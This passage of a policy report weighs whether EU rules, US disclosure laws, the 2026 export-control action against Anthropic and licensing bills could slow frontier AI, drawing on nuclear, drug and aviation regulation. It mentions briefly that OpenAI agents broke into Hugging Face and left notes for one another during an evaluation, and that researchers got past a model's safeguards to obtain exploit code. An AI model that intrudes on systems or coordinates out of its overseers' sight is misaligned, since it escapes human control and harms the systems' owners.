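Of these jurisdictions, the EU comes closest to having rules strong enough to slow frontier AI progress. The European Commission can ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to its *Article 93* page. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the most extreme measure available. The AI Office can first demand information, or access to a model to run its own evaluation. If the developer then offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding.

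A developer does not need the Commission's permission before it releases a model in Europe, so officials have to find a problem and build a case while the model may already be on sale. If they ordered a withdrawal, the company would lose its European sales but could keep selling the model elsewhere and using it to develop the next one in the United States.

The threat could still matter before release, especially to a company that expects a large share of its revenue from Europe. If it thinks a withdrawal is likely, it may add safeguards or launch later. The likelihood of a withdrawal depends partly on how well the AI Office can evaluate models. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The European Commission also says it prefers to start with technical discussions and use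 its formal powers if those fail.

The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, when it sent information requests to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. By October, Euronews was covering the episode under the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

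In the United States, only California's law is in force as of early December 2026. New York and Illinois cannot enforce theirs until January.

### The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure laws generally present them as a way to inform policy rather than to slow AI. They argue that legislators know too little about the risks to write good detailed rules, and that the companies have much of the missing information. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as choosing transparency over restrictions on capability in order to inform later policy. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) likewise presents it as a way to generate evidence.

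*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, a year after SB 53 passed, makes the fullest version of this argument. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials a way to check what they say. The paper calls this a critical first step, but says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents, and must prepare for recursive self-improvement. One of its writers has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, so both have a stake in how the law turns out.

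Disclosure laws also appeal because they cost little, which helps explain their political support. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, joined Anthropic in supporting the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and drew only five votes against it in the Senate. A yearly audit is a modest expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Legislators could pass the bill without the fight that a power to stop a model would have caused.

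Critics think the laws require too little given the dangers they describe. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares SB 53 with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections and institutional monitoring, and concludes that SB 53 is inadequate for a technology the law itself considers potentially catastrophic. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 would give the government no emergency power to intervene, even if a company's report revealed that a catastrophe was about to happen. Officials would have to find that power in another law or persuade the company to stop.

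## How Washington came to approve model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration held back the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, although the United States had no law written to keep a finished AI model from the public. It used export-control law against Anthropic, whose public model was off the market for 19 days. With OpenAI it relied on a request, and the company delayed its launch by 13 days.

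### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws, but did not release it widely. The news unsettled the Trump administration, which had rescinded its predecessor's AI rules and opposed new ones. By early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, examine their systems before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026).

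Tech Policy Press noted that some officials wanted more, and publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the president's order stalled for weeks because of infighting over how mandatory the programme should be.

On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that set up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes a "mandatory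 governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The disclaimer only kept officials from interpreting the order as granting a licensing power. Another clause preserved all the powers that agencies already had under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it.

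Three days later, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's unwillingness to address the government's concerns. Outsiders could not determine which account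 was right, because the government published neither its order nor its reasons at the time.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to such tricks, and that applying the same test to every developer would essentially halt new releases. If that is right, a regulator could ban new models indefinitely just by requiring safeguards that nobody can bypass.

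On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to report security risks and to work with the government on the release of current and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

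### What export-control law allows

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Such a rule doesn't affect sales of machine tools to Americans, but if a chatbot company serves users worldwide without checking their nationality, it has to cut off Americans too in order to comply with a ban on foreign users.

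The department normally works through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters are quick to issue. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

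The legal basis for using one against Anthropic was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One was a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep products from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

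Neither had supported anything like this before. The bureau had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, and companies still relied on that advice. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it. The letter also covered foreigners of every nationality, although the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

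The government can win a dispute that lasts two or three weeks even if its legal authority is doubtful, because a company that wants its product back will usually negotiate before it sues. Doubtful authority would be a poor basis for a year-long ban, because a developer with that much revenue at stake would have strong reason to go to court and might well win.

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small set of partners instead. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 partners got access, The Stack reported. OpenAI complied but objected, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

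CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without breaking any rule. But the government had forced a competitor's model off the market two weeks earlier. Kessler later made the connection himself when asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

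The threat of a shutdown can delay releases even if officials seldom carry it out. If a company counts only the days its model is off the market, waiting 13 days makes sense when the chance of a 19-day shutdown is above 13/19, or about two in three. But nobody knew beforehand that a shutdown would last only 19 days, and a company that feared 60 would wait if the chance was just over one in five. A shutdown after launch also cuts off customers who have started to rely on the model, which gives the company another reason to wait.

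The threat was probably not OpenAI's only reason to cooperate. Axios' source said the company was already working with the administration on the release before the action against Anthropic. If officials did approve Fable 5 before it went on sale, cooperation also does not guarantee that a company will be safe from government action.

### How much time the interventions cost

| Model | Who had to wait | Period in 2026 | Days |
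|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All users, after three days of public access | 12 June to 1 July | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | Approved US organizations | 12 June to 26 June | 14 |
| Mythos 5 | Other partners | 12 June to 1 July or later | 19 or more |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 partners | 26 June to 9 July | 13 |

If every model reached the public 19 days late, the best model on sale at any moment would have a time horizon about 11% shorter than otherwise, given that METR's time horizon doubles about every 110 days. That gap would stay the same if developers kept training while they waited. The delays would add up only if each review had to finish before work on the next model could begin, in which case a 30-day review would add 120 days to the development of four successive models.

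There is no sign that either company trained less in the meantime. Anthropic launched another model, Sonnet 5, on the day the controls ended. Neither its later unreleased models nor METR's study that autumn showed any slowdown. A two-week pause could easily go unnoticed in evidence this coarse, but a serious setback should have been visible.

The controls also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for two weeks. The government exempted them on 26 June, before it restored public access. If it had kept only the restriction on employees, customers would not have noticed, but Anthropic's research might have suffered more than it did from the lost sales. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of those two weeks.

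The interventions also took some staff and computing power away from building new models. Anthropic promised dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, though it gave no figures.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, and they finished on time. On 4 August they presented it to a handful of companies and told them the text would stay private. An official defended the secrecy in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying the government does not have to share a document with everyone just because it isn't classified. Industry sources worried in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) that companies that had missed the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

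The public knows about the framework only through leaks. According to Axios, it covers closed models, meaning those whose developers don't publish the underlying files, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. It defines neither condition clearly. Officials from several agencies review the models, so no single office is responsible for the decision. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that openly available models are exempt, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. The exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, or hurt them if customers come to prefer models that the government has checked.

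Officials asked for models as close to release as possible, which left out the months when a company tests and uses a model in-house. The OpenAI agents that later broke into Hugging Face began leaving notes for one another in early May, while they were evaluating an unreleased model. A review just before release would have come too late to catch that.

One leaked detail could make the framework much stronger. Axios reported that during the 30-day review, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff might have to stop using the model or use it less. The researchers would then lose their best tool for a month, which would slow their work on its successor. But the same report mentions high-security storage and detailed access logs, so the limit may be mainly a precaution against theft. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right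 without the framework's text. They also can't tell how long later reviews took, since a company can wait a month without announcing it.

### The September Accord

On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies met Trump at the White House and agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person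 board to oversee AI safety.

The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

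The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so they apply to models in internal use, which the release reviews mostly don't cover. A company that took the controls seriously might hold a model back from its own researchers until the monitoring worked, but nothing in these commitments lets the auditor or the government make it wait.

### A licence without a statute

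*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case against this arrangement. It argues that the president has taken control of model releases without clear authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. It warns that officials could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, or hold up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but the paper also cites the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk months before the export controls.

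The centre wants Congress to pass a law creating a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It does not object to the power itself, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Critics on the right also say the process amounts to licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained of policy made through private letters to individual companies. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether the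 controls on Fable 5 were wise. Bullock argues that even if they were, the government had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

The administration's main defence, that companies decide when to release their models, is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony about his bureau's tools. Its better argument is that the models were dangerous. Kessler said that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and Mayer Brown, despite its legal doubts, accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis in the models' reported hacking abilities. Nobody had a better tool ready in June, and Congress would have needed months at least to pass a statute.

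The arrangement can fairly be called licensing in its effect on OpenAI, but it differs from an ordinary licence in ways that matter for the pace of AI. Companies can release a model unless an official intervenes, whereas a licensing law would keep it off the market until an official approved it. Officials who want American companies to stay ahead are reluctant to intervene for long. A licensing law would also normally specify what a company had to prove, how long the agency could take and where to appeal. Anthropic had no such rules to rely on in June, and got its model back after 19 days because the Commerce Department reversed its decision.

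## What licensing did to the pace of nuclear power, drugs and aviation

People who want the state to license frontier AI often cite the American regulators of nuclear power, medicines and aircraft. All three can keep a product off the market and also control some of the earlier development work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a company needs permission even to test-fly a new aircraft or build a test reactor. The burden is on the applicant to show that its product meets the standard, rather than on the regulator to prove that the product is dangerous.

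| Industry | Permission before building or testing | Permission before use or sale | Length of review | Events behind the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Construction permit | Operating licence, before loading fuel | Construction permit: about 30 months in the late 1970s, 14 to 18 months in 2026 | An agency that both promoted and policed reactors (split in 1974); the Three Mile Island accident (1979) |
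| Drugs | Plan for tests on people, since 1962 | Approval for safety since 1938, and for efficacy since 1962 | 7 months in 1962, 27 months after 1967 | A poisonous medicine (1937); thalidomide (early 1960s) |
| Aircraft | Experimental certificate, before test flights | Type certificate for the design | About five and a half years for the Boeing 737 MAX, including its development | A mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon (1956) |

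### Nuclear power

In the late 1960s an American utility could plan, license and build a reactor in six or seven years. By 1979 it took ten or eleven, according to *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (Ehrlich, 1979). Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983 and ordered no new ones after 1978.

Reactor orders had already stopped by March 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues the licences, to tighten its rules sharply. The timing doesn't fit very well with blaming the commission for the halt in orders.

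Slower growth in demand probably mattered more than licensing. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that electricity use grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6% a year over the following decade. Utilities had ordered plants to meet demand that never arrived. They were also running short of money. Almost 80% had one of the two best credit ratings at the start of the 1970s, but by 1981 fewer than a quarter did. After inflation, the cost of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold, while the cost of a coal plant, which needs no nuclear licence, rose about threefold over the same period.

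Ehrlich looked at why individual projects missed their target dates. Weak demand and trouble raising money caused the longest delays, over a year on average. Safety and environmental questions raised during licensing typically added about six months, though they added two years for some reactors. Public objections added about another six months. About two-thirds of the total delay would have remained whatever Congress did to the licensing process. These figures probably understate the effect of regulation, because a utility that expected a slow review would have set a later target date.

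Regulation had a clearer effect on plants already under construction. Pielke notes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the number of regulatory guides rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Reactors half-built at the time of Three Mile Island cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on how this happened. It tracked the cost of one standard reactor design from 1976 to 1987 and found that 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services and site supervision. Builders were paying more people to redesign, inspect and redo the same plant. The study cites a 1988 government account that attributes this to new safety rules and the rework they caused, along with poor planning and low morale.

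To separate these causes, the researchers examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections slowing the work on site. Regulation's full share is probably higher, since some of the redesign was also for safety. But this building accounts for only a few per cent of a plant's cost, and crews also lost a lot of time waiting for tools and materials.

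Other countries license reactors too, but their construction times have differed. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) found that construction times rose in Western countries but stayed short and stable in East Asia. In *3 Reasons Nuclear Power Plants Are More Expensive in the West*, McMahon quotes a contributor to an MIT study who attributed the difference largely to how well companies manage construction.

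The American delays may also have made reactors somewhat safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating-licence reviews took 10% longer later had about 4% fewer reportable safety events. The study controlled for many other differences between reactors, but it can't rule out that the utilities with slow reviews were more careful for other reasons.

### Drugs

The United States has required approval of new drugs since 1938, the year after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The original law required a company to show only that its drug was safe. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not reject the application within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

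Congress made drug approval much stricter in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The FDA had never approved thalidomide, so the old law had arguably worked, but the scandal led Congress to pass a stalled bill. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to submit a plan before testing it on people. The new law also effectively ended automatic approval after 60 days.

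Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* counts 76 new chemical entities (drugs based on compounds not sold before) reaching the market from 1967 to 1971, compared with 233 from 1957 to 1961. Research spending kept rising over the same years, so each new drug became far more expensive to develop.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect in 1973. He built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from pre-1962 measures of demand, such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then used it to forecast how many drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. Far fewer appeared, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

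Grabowski and colleagues object that this method attributes the effects of other changes after 1962 to the law. The FDA's commissioner argued that chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Doctors and companies may also have become more cautious after thalidomide regardless of the law, and advances in toxicology would have led companies to run more tests anyway.

The FDA's further suggestion that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant is a weaker explanation. Peltzman found that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective even before 1962, so removing them could not account for a drop of this size. New drugs' share of total sales also fell about as steeply as their number.

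Grabowski and colleagues isolated the effect of the amendments by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. If everything except American regulation affected both countries equally, the amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. The paper's more careful estimates are that they multiplied it by 1.8 to 2.3.

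This comparison is better evidence than Peltzman's, and the estimated effect of regulation is still large. However, the British figures cover only two years before 1962, which weakens the comparison. Britain also introduced a milder safety review in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American rules. Regulation may therefore have caused part of the British decline too, in which case the comparison would understate its effect.

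Patients sometimes waited a long time for drugs that were available elsewhere. *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes most regulation, reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain.

Review times fell again after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. Later fees for generic drugs, the cheap copies of older medicines, offer some evidence on the effects of faster approval. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that many more generics entered the market after Congress renewed and revised those fees in 2017, and that prices fell. Easier approval of copies also discouraged companies from developing new drugs, but the paper estimates consumers gained more than they lost. It also finds very large net benefits from the accelerated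 approval of vaccines in 2020.

### Aviation

The federal government has certified aircraft since 1926, partly because manufacturers wanted the public to trust them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dates from 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Before a new model can carry passengers, its manufacturer must get a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules.

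Certifying a modern airliner requires far more checks than the FAA's staff could do, so the agency authorizes employees of the manufacturer to carry out many of them on its behalf. This delegation keeps certification from becoming a bottleneck, but the people doing the checks work for a company that wants the plane approved.

The Boeing 737 MAX became the standard example of how certification can fail. Its MCAS software could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane carried two. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

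The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, saw this as regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police. The Transportation Department's inspector general was more restrained but reached a similar view in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021).

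Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the rules needed repair. Because the checks before launch had been too light, the FAA ended up grounding the MAX for about 20 months.

The MAX also shows how licensing can shape what companies build. It was the twelfth variation on a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing needed only an amended certificate. Manufacturers have a reason to keep modifying old designs if regulators approve those faster than new ones. Under a licensing law, an AI company could likewise present each model as an update to one that already had a licence.

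### Which features of licensing cause delay

Requiring approval does not necessarily slow an industry much. Drug companies needed approval throughout the 1940s and 1950s, and by the end of that period they were introducing more than 50 new drugs a year, a record. The 60-day limit on reviews helped, because an undecided official had to find grounds for rejection in that time or let the drug through, whereas without the limit indecision delayed the drug.

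The standard of proof probably mattered even more. Average review times rose by 20 months after 1962, but Grabowski and colleagues use estimates in which the lag between research spending and a drug's launch grew from 2.5 years to 8. Most of the added time therefore came before the application, while companies gathered evidence. If an AI law required developers to show that a model was safe without specifying what evidence would be enough, testing could take far longer than the official review.

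Nuclear regulators had a similar difficulty because they were uncertain how likely a serious accident was. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the study it had used to estimate that chance. Ehrlich describes its rules as a strategy of avoiding risk during this uncertainty. Regulators in that position can always justify asking for one more safeguard, and adding one halfway through construction costs much more than including it in the original plans.

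Ehrlich calculated that approving standard reactor designs in advance could cut the safety review by 12 to 18 months. But to get the full benefit, the commission would have had to stop requiring changes to existing reactors. That would have meant treating the technology as mature and its risks as acceptable, and few people who want to license AI would say that about frontier models.

Utilities had to get a permit before building a reactor, which delayed construction directly because they could do little on site while they waited. But they can complete some of that review earlier, when a wait is less disruptive. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, obtained approval for its Clinch River site in 2019, years before it was ready to build a reactor there.

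The officials in charge can affect the pace of licensing as much as the text of the law does. Reactors still need separate permission for construction and operation, but a 2025 executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to work faster. Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) reports that the Clinch River construction permit took 14 months, four months less than planned. A four-reactor plant in Texas got its permit on an 18-month schedule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). The commission adopted new licensing rules in March 2026, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect them to halve the cost of an application. If a legislature passed a licensing law to slow AI, a later president could use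 the same law to approve models quickly.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Frontier AI, like aviation, has very few companies, so a regulator could get to know each applicant well. But it would also depend on them for expertise, as the FAA depends on Boeing, because many of the people best able to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Delegating the tests to developers would keep the process quick but recreate the conflict of interest in the 737 MAX's certification.

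AI models have much shorter product cycles than reactors or drugs. A reactor runs for decades and a successful drug can sell for many years, so an extra year of review removes only part of the return. At the pace METR estimates, the time horizon of AI models doubles five times in 18 months. If a regulator took 18 months to review each model, as the nuclear commission did for the Texas plant, and developers kept up their pace in-house, the best model on sale would have about one thirty-second of the time horizon of the best model in existence.

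Developers might still sell such an old model at home if all their competitors had to wait equally long. Abroad, they would face rivals that had not had to wait, or they could launch there first. After 1962, American drug companies increasingly introduced their discoveries in Britain before, or instead of, the United States.

AI also lacks an agreed safety test. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval could still work because all frontier developers follow much the same sequence of steps, which gives a regulator natural points to check a model. That helps a regulator decide when to test, but not what result is good enough. The FDA can compare patients who took a drug with those who didn't, but nobody has an equally simple way to find out whether a model would deceive its developers or help someone make a weapon.

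Nuclear and aviation regulators assess complicated designs using safety cases, in which a company sets out its full argument that a system is safe and the regulator looks for flaws. Researchers have begun adapting these to AI, but *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) found little work on AI safety cases for industries such as nuclear power, and the two examples it cites concern hypothetical systems. With so little prior work to draw on, a regulator could demand proof that no company can supply, as Anthropic thought the Commerce Department was doing in June 2026. It could also accept whatever evidence companies have, but then the licence might delay them very little.

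A frontier model can also do damage before anyone sells it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, while a new drug harms few people until it leaves the laboratory. The FDA can therefore concentrate on human trials and sales, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests that AI may need licences for development as well as release, because someone could steal a model before it is released.

Experimental flight certificates and test-reactor permits are precedents for regulating a technology while it is still being developed. But *AI Behind Closed Doors* considers pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides closer to AI, because their harms can spread widely and are hard to reverse, while an accident with a test plane or test reactor usually stays local.

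An unreleased AI model can still help its developer build the next one, which may be the most important difference from drugs and reactors for the pace of AI. A drug without approval earns nothing and treats nobody outside a trial, and a reactor without an operating licence generates no power. Controlling sales alone would not prevent developers from using unreleased models in this way.

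## Bills to license frontier AI in the United States, 2023 to 2026

Members of Congress have proposed licensing advanced AI since 2023, but none of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The proposals differ in who or what would need a licence or approval. In 2023 two senators proposed licensing the companies that build models. The most detailed bill so far would license those companies' auditors instead, and a bill from December 2026 would require approval for each model before its release.

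### The Blumenthal–Hawley proposals

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law (Office of Sen. Blumenthal). It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents.

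This licence would belong to the company, so a developer with good procedures could release successive models without reapplying. The oversight body could audit applicants, and people harmed by a model could sue. But the framework set no fines, no deadline for decisions, no pass mark for the tests and no route of appeal, and it did not mention in-house use. Any effect on the pace of AI would have depended on those details. Licensing had industry support in 2023, when, according to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models.

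The senators' next proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, was a disclosure bill. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, explains that developers would have to give a new Energy Department programme almost everything about an advanced model before deploying it. That includes the training data and the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The programme would evaluate dangers such as loss of control, and within 360 days officials would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan could recommend licensing or even nationalization.

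An alarming evaluation might therefore have led to a later law, but it would not by itself have kept the model off the market. MIRI supports the bill but regrets that it requires no disclosure before training or in-house use. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

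### FRONTIER would license the auditors

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have licensed auditors and, as ArcaMax reported, required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it would also have given a statutory basis to CAISI, which the Commerce Department had created. Federal testing of models would have stayed voluntary, and the draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

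Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that pace fast for Congress on any subject.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the government license private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check frontier developers. An applicant would send a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer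 had ignored the advice.

Only "very large" developers would have to hire an IVO. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the company's safeguards were good enough, both for models used in-house and for those on sale. The company would have 14 days to respond, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the response was adequate. A company that refused to cooperate would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

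None of this would normally delay a model. The company could train, use and release models while the IVO was working, and the bill does not itself require the company to follow the IVO's recommendations. The audits would also start late, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence.

The IVOs would apply the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each IVO would propose its own way of measuring this, so two IVOs could judge the same model differently. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked for safety standards that the government sets and can enforce.

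### The emergency order, step by step

FRONTIER's strongest provision lets the Commerce Secretary stop a particular model. The procedure in the July text is as follows:

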